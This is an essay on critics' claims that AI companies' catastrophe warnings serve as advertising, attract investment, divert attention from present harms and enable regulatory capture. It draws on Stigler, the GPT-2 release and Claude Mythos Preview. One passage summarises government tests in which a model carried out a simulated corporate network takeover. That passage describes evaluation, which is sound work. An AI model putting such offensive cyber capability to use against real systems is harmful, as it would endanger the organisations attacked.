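# The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe serve industry hype and regulatory capture

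## What the accusation says and the terms it uses

Some of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence warn that it could destroy humanity. Critics say this warning serves the companies' interests, no matter who gives it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In November it went public at $83 a share and raised more than $107 billion, counting a private placement. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that this was the largest sum ever raised in an initial public offering.

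In this debate, an existential risk is the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes in its glossary that some writers on AI ethics use the term more widely, for dangers that threaten the existence of one person or community. A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

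The dispute predates the share sale. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Researchers who study the harms AI already causes objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers. Bristow and colleagues, who aim to describe both sides without taking one, list ways talk of extinction can benefit a technology company: it can make the product sound powerful, help with recruitment, encourage investment, give executives influence over regulators, burden rivals with red tape, and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance.

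### Four claims

Apart from recruitment, the list contains four claims. The advertising claim is that warnings make people think AI is more capable than it is. The investment claim is that they bring in money. The diversion claim is that they draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and low pay. The capture claim is that they justify rules that protect incumbents, the firms already established in the market.

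People who make one of these claims tend to make the others as well, but each could be true without the others. Warnings of catastrophe could convince customers that the software is very good while making investors fear lawsuits and stay away. Investment could also grow while legislators continued to address present harms, as some have done. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law review article hostile to most such statutes, cites a 2024 Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination and a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. If warnings took up every hearing but led to no statute, they would displace other business without protecting any company's market. And a costly safety law would burden small developers even if the warnings had impressed no customers.

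The diversion claim, that companies escape regulation, is in tension with the capture claim, that they use it as protection against rivals. No company can do both through the same rule, because a rule that keeps rivals out has to impose costs, and the incumbent pays them too, though they are smaller relative to its size.

Critics can explain in two ways why a company would both seek regulation and resist it. The company might want strict rules for a superhuman system that nobody has built and none for privacy or copyright. Bristow and colleagues record roughly this complaint about firms that appear to call for regulation while avoiding it for "lesser" technologies. Or the company might resist every rule until a harsh law looks likely and then offer a milder one. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, says one reason AI firms would try to steer their regulators is to get ahead of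 costlier legislation. Both explanations are coherent, but each needs its own evidence. A company's fight against a privacy bill in one year is weak evidence of whether it wanted a licence requirement in another.

### Lies, convenient beliefs and side effects

Critics also differ over what the warners believe and intend. Some think the warners are lying, while others think they believe what they say but still gain from it. The mildest view is that the warnings help industry whatever anyone intends, and that the warners may gain nothing. R Street calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" but worries about alliances between them and profit-seeking firms, a pattern known as Baptists and bootleggers. Bristow and colleagues report the view that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. These accusations are much weaker than fraud, but they are harder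 to answer because proof of good faith does not rebut them.

The evidence needed depends on the claim and the version of it. If the advertising claim alleges a lie, then someone at the company privately thinks the product is far less dangerous than he tells the public. Messages, internal forecasts or testimony from former employees could show this. If he believes the warning and enjoys the publicity, it matters whether he still gives the warning when it starts to frighten customers away. The side-effect version doesn't depend on what executives believe. It can be tested by measuring whether people who have heard the warning rate the product as more capable, or buy more of it, than people who have not.

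With investment, a lie would be a statement to investors that management does not believe, and internal papers would again be the place to look for evidence. Sincere belief combined with gain is harder to establish. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that just before Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company discusses the risks because it thinks they are "avoidable". He could have said this whether or not he believed it, so it helps more to know whether he held the belief before he had shares to sell, and whether people with nothing to sell hold it too. To show that investment is a side effect of the warnings, one would have to separate their influence on investors from that of the business itself. WGCU reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion, and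 investors may have needed no further reason.

Diversion can be deliberate, if a company brings up extinction to keep wages or copyright out of the conversation, and lobbying papers might show this. It can also happen innocently. A researcher who ranks extinction first will spend a half-hour meeting with a minister on extinction, and the minister's time is limited. Whether present harms lose out depends on whether attention and money for extinction risk really come out of attention and money for present harms. People can measure this in press coverage, grants and parliamentary time, and Bristow and colleagues place it among the disputed claims that researchers have begun to test.

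In the deceitful version of the capture claim, executives ask for safety rules they think are pointless in order to hurt competitors. In the convenient version, they think the rules are necessary and notice that competitors will suffer. To establish the side-effect version, it is enough to compare each firm's costs before and after the rule. Theorists disagree about whether a rule that only has this side effect counts as capture.

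### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered toward the interests of the firms it is meant to control. The classic source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although the phrase "regulatory capture" doesn't appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit, contrary to the belief that governments regulate chiefly to protect the public. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

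Stigler argued that an industry can want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (and in favour of products that go with its own), and fixed prices. Money would draw newcomers into the industry to claim a share of it, so he hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. In 1971 he observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a single new trunk line start since the board's creation in 1938.

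Stigler's example is truck regulation. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler compared the limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks threatened the railways mostly on short hauls) and where the roads were better. One would expect this pattern if organised interests had influenced the limits in their favour. The pattern does not show who wrote the limits, though Stigler thought the railways' part was beyond dispute in some states.

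Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which fits poorly with the charge that regulation favours big firms. When the United States rationed imports of cheap oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. He considered this typical of industries with many firms. Frontier AI has few. R Street cites research in which the lead has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, so it is unclear how far Stigler's finding applies to it.

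Later economists widened the subject. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed work on revolving doors between agencies and industry, lobbying by supplying information, and threats. Dickinson quotes its two definitions of capture. In the wide sense, capture is the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", and in the narrow sense it is the process by which "regulated monopolies end up manipulating the state agencies that are supposed to control them". A charity that persuades a parliament to pass a law fits only the wide definition.

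The two definitions also differ over where capture takes place. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the act behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railways. He wrote that such a commission would take the railways' view more and more as it grew older. Olney was describing the capture of an existing agency, which happens through habit, staff and lax enforcement. When firms help write the rules that will bind them, their influence comes earlier, in the legislature, and leaves traces in drafts, amendments and testimony. The Texas truck limits are an example of this earlier influence. Much of the argument over AI also concerns this stage, because it is about bills, of which R Street counts more than 1,500 in state legislatures within a year. Early influence can last, since an agency will find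 it hard to serve the public under a statute written for the industry.

How much proof should an accuser have to bring? Stigler thought that one should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. If he was right, the side-effect version of the capture claim collapses into the deliberate one: show that a rule hurts small firms and you have shown what it was for. The Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this. Every rule makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. An accuser, in their view, owes three things:

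- an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, with that intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

For Carpenter and Moss, neither motive nor benefit alone is enough to prove regulatory capture. Scholars have quoted Olney's letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss treat it as evidence only of what one interested lawyer expected. Similarly, an AI executive's request for a licensing law would show that the executive wanted the law, but not whether it was passed, whether it harmed the public, or whether the request had anything to do with it. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, and accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

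By their standard, a rule can hurt small firms without any capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays examples from Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further: the drug trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Large firms bear the fixed costs of both more easily, and many small banks left the market after the reforms, yet such rules may do more good than harm. Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, special interests have made a rule worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, or with an entirely new one. A critic who wants to abolish a rule rather than mend it therefore has to show strong capture.

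Capture can also mean less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call capture corrosive when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most recent complaints concern this kind. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) refers partly to this kind when it warns that capture could hinder efforts to make AI safe. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, uses the term "corporate capture" and finds 249 cases of it in 100 articles published around the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. Its method, fitting articles to a list of patterns, falls some way short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Two people can therefore agree that AI companies have captured their regulators but want opposite remedies, because one is thinking of rules the companies obtained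 and the other of rules they prevented.

### Licences, thresholds and open weights

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs permission before training or releasing a model. This is the AI proposal closest to Stigler's control of entry. Trucking firms in his day needed a federal certificate, and the number of licensed carriers fell for decades even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications came in each year.

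A threshold is the amount of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies to a developer. Only the largest companies pay for compliance if the threshold is high, which counts against the capture claim, but with a low threshold or none, a start-up pays much the same fixed costs as a large company. Preemption occurs when a national law overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. Carpenter and Moss note that federal bank regulators used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to set aside state mortgage laws. A company that asks for a national AI law may therefore be asking for less regulation than it already faces.

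Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot recall the copies, so a rule that holds developers responsible for later uses burdens them more than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Open-weight models also compete with paid models, which gives critics a reason to suspect the motives of anyone who calls them dangerous.

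### The camps, and the facts they dispute

Progressive critics, many of whom study bias, privacy or labour, want firmer control of AI companies and think talk of extinction gets in the way. Libertarian critics want few AI-specific laws. Dickinson would leave most disputes to the ordinary courts, while R Street would leave them to private standards and insurers. Developers of open-weight models and start-up investors fear rules that only large firms can afford. AI safety researchers consider uncontrollable AI a serious possibility and want precautions before anyone builds it. Company leaders such as Amodei share the worry but build anyway because they believe they can avoid the danger. Others who warn of catastrophe see such companies as part of the danger. The National reports that on the eve of Anthropic's first trading day, about 80 researchers, executives and academics, including the computer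 scientist Judea Pearl, called the company reckless. The camps do not follow party lines. Bristow and colleagues find that some people on both the left and the right take the threat of uncontrollable AI seriously, and some do not.

Bristow and colleagues see the likelihood of AI escaping human control as the deepest factual disagreement. It affects the others, and also how much good faith people grant each other, since someone who puts the chance near zero will naturally look for another reason why others talk about it. The narrower disagreements are about whether investors reward warnings, whether concern about extinction takes time and money from other causes, which developers the laws bind, how dangerous open-weight models are, and who pays the people who warn.

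Even opponents of regulation disagree about whether technology companies seek rules against their rivals at all. Dickinson writes that firms that call for regulation often play a decisive part in shaping it and turn public fears into "private moats". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also argues against a central AI regulator, says the technology industry has been remarkably unlikely to lobby for such moats in recent decades. It argues that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

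## The charge that warnings advertise AI

### Criti-hype

The advertising claim began as a complaint about critics of technology. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, observed that many critics take their facts from the companies they criticise. He called this criti-hype. For example, a start-up announces that its invention will transform society, and the critic agrees but describes the transformation as a disaster. The critic may be right that such an invention would be terrible, but he hasn't checked whether it works.

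Vinsel wrote before the chatbot boom, and his best-known examples concern social media. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that firms such as Google and Facebook gather data on people to predict and shape what they do. In the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), former employees of such firms describe how the platforms steer their users. Vinsel objected that both rely on the companies' own account of how well they can steer people, the same account they give advertisers. In remarks that Belshaw collects in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, the writer Cory Doctorow calls the overblown version of Facebook's powers the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors".

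On this view, critics publicize the seller's product for free. They may even do it better than the seller, because readers don't expect critics to flatter the product. Critics do get attention in return, and so do journalists. When Vice had Vinsel on a podcast about AI doom, its technology desk, Motherboard, admitted that it was often fond of the genre itself.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, applies the point to AI. Citing Vinsel, she observes that critics, like developers, describe AI in magical or superhuman language. She defines AI hype as any claim about what a system can do that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. By that definition, a warning can be hype, as a promise can, but not if good evidence supports it.

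### From warning to sale

Vinsel was writing about outsiders, but by early 2023 the people selling AI were voicing these fears too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said it would one day be quite easy to do great harm with such models. That May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* points out that they signed voluntarily.

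The columnist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that it suited OpenAI's marketing for an executive to keep telling the public how worried he was about his own product. In Merchant's view, OpenAI was selling fearsome power, so it had no reason to worry about scaring customers off.

The argument needs several steps. First, software that could take over the world must be very capable, so anyone who warns of a takeover has asserted that capability without having to argue for it. Opponents tend to dispute the danger and may not examine the claim of capability.

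The audience can rarely test either claim. Thais notes that exaggerated claims leave the checking to customers, regulators and outside researchers, who often lack the skill or access to do it. Her example is Baidu, a Chinese technology company that cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to get better figures for its marketing. Others could run the test behind Baidu's claim. A forecast of catastrophe is harder to check because no result obtained today could refute it.

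The press then repeats the claims of danger and power together. Thomas Friedman of the New York Times interrupted his writing about a war with Iran to tell readers about a new Anthropic model, as Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. Social media do the same with individuals' warnings. In an article prompted by the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier departure from the company, accompanied by a warning that "the world is in peril", drew roughly a million views in 48 hours. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, identifies four building blocks of the hype, including talk of AI as either an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling, and the spectacle of technology giants at war with each other.

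Finally, buyers have to conclude that such a powerful product will be useful to them. This is the weak step, because something can be powerful and dangerous but useless to a particular buyer, as nerve gas is to an insurance company.

How well a warning advertises AI depends on the danger it describes. An AI that will take a clerk's job must be able to do the clerk's work, so a warning about job losses is very nearly a sales pitch. The link between hacking and commercial usefulness is a little less direct, but Anthropic has drawn it. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the company's model's strength in cybersecurity to a general ability to understand and modify complex software, which many firms would pay for. Warnings of extinction have much less to do with customers' needs. They mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, and they give a manager choosing invoicing software almost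 no information about the systems on sale.

In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson observes that executives now talk less about extinction and more about lost jobs and cyberattacks. That shift would make sense if the warnings were advertising and executives had learned which ones sell, but also if the models had become better at office work and hacking.

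Merchant offers an argument that avoids the weak step. He thinks OpenAI's future depends more on large companies than on individual subscribers, and that large companies buy automation out of fear of missing out. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that this fear did much to spread automation through factories in the 1970s and 1980s. A manager who is sure that competitors will adopt a technology may buy it without knowing what it is for. This plausibly explains some purchases, but the manager fears falling behind other firms, and a prediction that AI will transform the economy would provoke that fear just as well as a warning that it may end the world.

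### GPT-2

Critics most often cite models that their makers held back. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, but it didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

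OpenAI hedged its announcement. It reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and did worse on technical ones. It called withholding the model "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It never called the model too dangerous to release. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking the company to publish the model, traces that phrase to the media coverage. Seven years later, Olson still wrote that OpenAI had held GPT-2 back "because it was too dangerous".

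The accusation of hype came at once. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern who was impressed by the model, already discusses it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought the risks deserved debate but objected to hints of danger without evidence. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he doubted the fanfare was warranted.

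OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version had about 8% of the full model's parameters, and larger ones followed in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave time to study risks and benefits. The full model came out in November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and had tested this with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. People surveyed by Cornell University rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version.

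So the feared misuse was possible, but hardly anyone seems to have tried it. The lack of harm does not quite refute the warning, because the public did not have the full model for most of those nine months. But a version that people found almost as convincing was available from August, so the last part of the delay probably prevented very little. OpenAI was overcautious, as it had said it might be, and most of the exaggeration came from other people.

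The GPT-2 announcement was an odd advertisement, because OpenAI had no commercial product to sell. It could still advertise the laboratory, and the announcement did invite readers to apply for jobs. Merchant argues that OpenAI earned respect by showing off its systems while urging caution, and that this respect made its later warnings credible.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all signed the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls the decision an unusual move. Anthropic claimed a leap in the model's ability to find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them. It said the model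 had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

Access went to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and set participants' price at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $125 per million written.

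Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that 99% of the flaws were still unaddressed. A company can't responsibly publish the details of unaddressed flaws, so anyone without access had to take Anthropic's word.

Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and compared Mythos to GPT-2, but she conceded that she could hardly judge the warnings without some insight into the model. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such alarms were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Altman, now on the other side of the argument, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to someone who builds a bomb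 and then offers a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers they pick, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He is a direct competitor of Anthropic, and he also granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the tests made the job easier than it would be in real life, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

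The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model itself. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

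AISI's caveats support Marcus's first objection. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial plant. A newer checkpoint later completed that one too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

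Two months after the launch, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit known flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, but it is hard to reconcile with "incrementally better".

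Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same $100 million in credits. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

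Anthropic therefore told the truth about the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it may have given the model credit for finding flaws when the results partly came from spending. The most frightening claims came from others. Friedman worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid, and nothing AISI measured comes close to that. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model, and how worried should we be?* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed that the capabilities mattered, but that some did not accept the most alarming claims.

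In June, Marcus also complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the model was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release", and that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and sold it to anyone who would pay. Anthropic had made safeguards a condition of release. On 2 June it said that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Marcus's complaint would be damaging if the model was just as dangerous with the guardrails as without them, and it is fair to ask whether Anthropic really built the necessary safeguards within days. The company did not make every model generally available. On its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it describes two earlier successors, Mythos 5 and 5.1, as limited to small groups of vetted organisations.

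The Mythos warning could help sell Anthropic's products even where it was accurate. AISI's results would make good marketing material, and free credits let some of the world's largest software buyers try the product. By June Anthropic was also offering Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan customers' code for flaws, so Altman's joke about the shelter was partly fair. Yet the Mythos warning, which had several products behind it, was largely right, while the GPT-2 warning, which had none, was overdone. Advertising can be accurate, and it would be strange to hold the accuracy of this warning against Anthropic.

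The way Anthropic presented the warning is better evidence that it wanted publicity than the warning itself. Anthropic could have given its partners access quietly and let AISI publish first. Instead it released a blog post and what Olson calls a slick video. In its defence, Anthropic wanted defenders to patch their software before other companies had similar models, which it expected within 6 to 12 months, and a quiet announcement would have reached fewer defenders.

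### Selling by fear

Defenders of the warnings reply that hardly any industry sells its product by saying it may kill the customer. Kayser-Bril (2026), a critic of the AI industry, recalls in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research, and for decades other industries followed them in sowing doubt about the harm they did. Kayser-Bril says the AI companies do something radically different and flood the debate with future risks. But the fact that no tobacco company tried to sell its product through fear is some reason to doubt that fear is good advertising.

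Critics can answer that AI's harms and benefits are supposed to come from the same ability, as they do in Anthropic's account of why Mythos can hack, so a warning about the danger also suggests that the product is useful. A cigarette's danger suggests nothing good about the cigarette. A smoker can also avoid much of the risk by not smoking, but a company that refuses to buy AI may lose business and is no safer from extinction than one that buys it, so the warning gives it no reason to refuse.

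This explains why the warnings need not put business customers off, but it doesn't show that they attract any. The warnings also reach voters and employees, who may dislike the companies because of them. Capital Brief remarks that AI executives seem baffled when the public believes what they say.

An experiment on buyers could settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one for warnings of AI catastrophe. Olson points to studies going back to the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. Those studies fit the AI warnings poorly, because saying that a product may be too powerful to be safe is closer to boasting than to admitting a weakness.

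A proper test would give several groups of purchasing managers the same description of an AI product. One group would also read that the technology might end humanity, and another would read an equally strong claim about its abilities with no mention of danger. Without the second group, the test couldn't show whether managers were willing to pay more because of the warning or because it made the technology sound powerful. It would also help to test warnings about hacking and lost jobs separately, because a manager may see a use for a model that can hack but not for one that can end the world.

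## The progressive charge: distant catastrophe displaces present harms

Even if warnings of catastrophe don't help sell AI, they could do harm by taking attention away from people AI already hurts. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender make this case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2024). They say the real threats are wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not "the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also cite discrimination in housing and health care, software that cheats workers out of wages, and the often traumatic work of contractors who label data to keep chatbots from producing the worst material.

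Hanna and Bender think AI companies gain from the neglect of present harms. In the summer of 2023, executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender call these commitments toothless. They say corporate laboratories justify such gestures with pseudoscientific reports that draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, and they urge regulators not to fall for "this maneuver".

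They also compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase, and say that chatbots cannot reason. That comparison is much less convincing now that Mythos has taken over a simulated corporate network in the British government's tests. But most of the harms on their list don't depend on it, since a faulty match can put an innocent man in jail whether or not chatbots can reason.

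Bender co-wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which likened language models to parrots that repeat text without understanding it. She and her co-authors answered the 2023 pause letter with their own statement. One of those co-authors, Timnit Gebru, regards the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature took a similar view: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes that sentence in order to dispute it.

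The worry predates both ChatGPT and the executives' warnings of 2023. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) feared that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

### How the diversion is supposed to work

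The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, extends the charge from warnings about AI to promises about it. AI companies repeatedly say they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that might solve any problem takes priority over any harm done by building it. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people aren't set up to cooperate against climate change anyway. On this reasoning, it is better to build the data centres and let AGI find the answer.

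AI Now thinks talk of extinction has much the same effect. In its view, such talk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, encourages an arms race with China, and reduces policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. A rule about how employers may use hiring software does neither, so it gets left out of the debate.

Kayser-Bril, who drew the contrast with the tobacco industry, uses official statements to date the turn toward future risks. American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. A few months after that, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

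This sequence of events does not establish a cause. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 papers and the 2023 speech, so officials may have changed their language because the technology had changed. Fear of extinction would also be an odd reason to weaken a law on AI. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives plotted any of this. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how powerful the story was and kept telling it, which is the convenient-belief version of the charge.

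Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the panic about AI is an inverted moral panic. In a classic moral panic, as the sociologist Stanley Cohen described it, the press and the authorities inflate a minor incident into a threat to society and blame a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix say the alarm about AI comes largely from the industry's own leaders and investors, and its target is an imaginary, autonomous machine. On this account, people who fear "AI" as a single agent stop asking which company built a system and who decided to use it. Even protesters hostile to AI would also be producing what Vinsel called criti-hype.

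### What these critics want instead

Existing law covers much of what the critics complain about. Labour law can deal with software that underpays workers, and copyright law can deal with companies that train models on books without paying the authors. Privacy law restricts what companies may do with personal data. Liability law can make the seller or user of a faulty system compensate the people it injures. Competition law is relevant to AI Now's complaint that a handful of companies control the data and computing power that large models need.

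Luccioni and LaCroix therefore want governments to repurpose existing regulation and hold institutions accountable. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender ask policymakers to start from research on actual harm, including how automated systems disempower the poor and intensify the policing of Black and Indigenous families. Governments can do all of this without a view on when AGI will arrive. It would cost the companies money now, so critics are suspicious when executives would rather discuss the future.

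The camp is less united on new laws specific to AI. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" names no single class of technology, so any policy meant to govern "AI" as such must fail. Yet the AI Act is such a policy, and scholarship on present harms helped shape it, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025).

### Safety methods as a way around the law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine AI companies' technical methods rather than their statements. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that the designers of file-sharing networks had written code partly to minimise the burden of copyright law. Yew and Judge think AI companies use protective technologies in a similar way, either to keep their conduct outside an existing law ("avoidance") or to influence future laws ("change").

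They describe three means of avoidance. The first is encryption. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match encrypted records, so that Google could learn whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google could say that neither company saw the other's personal data, and still learn more about its users. The second is decentralised training, in which companies train a model on users' own devices and never collect their raw data. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that such methods would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets. The third is training on synthetic data, which other AI models generate. Adobe advertises its image generator, Firefly, as safe from copyright claims, but up to 14% of the training images may have come from Midjourney, a rival generator trained on real-world data.

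They seek change through open-source releases, evaluations and alignment. Google asked the European Commission to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that innovation depends on it. The final law exempts open-source software, except in high-risk and some other uses.

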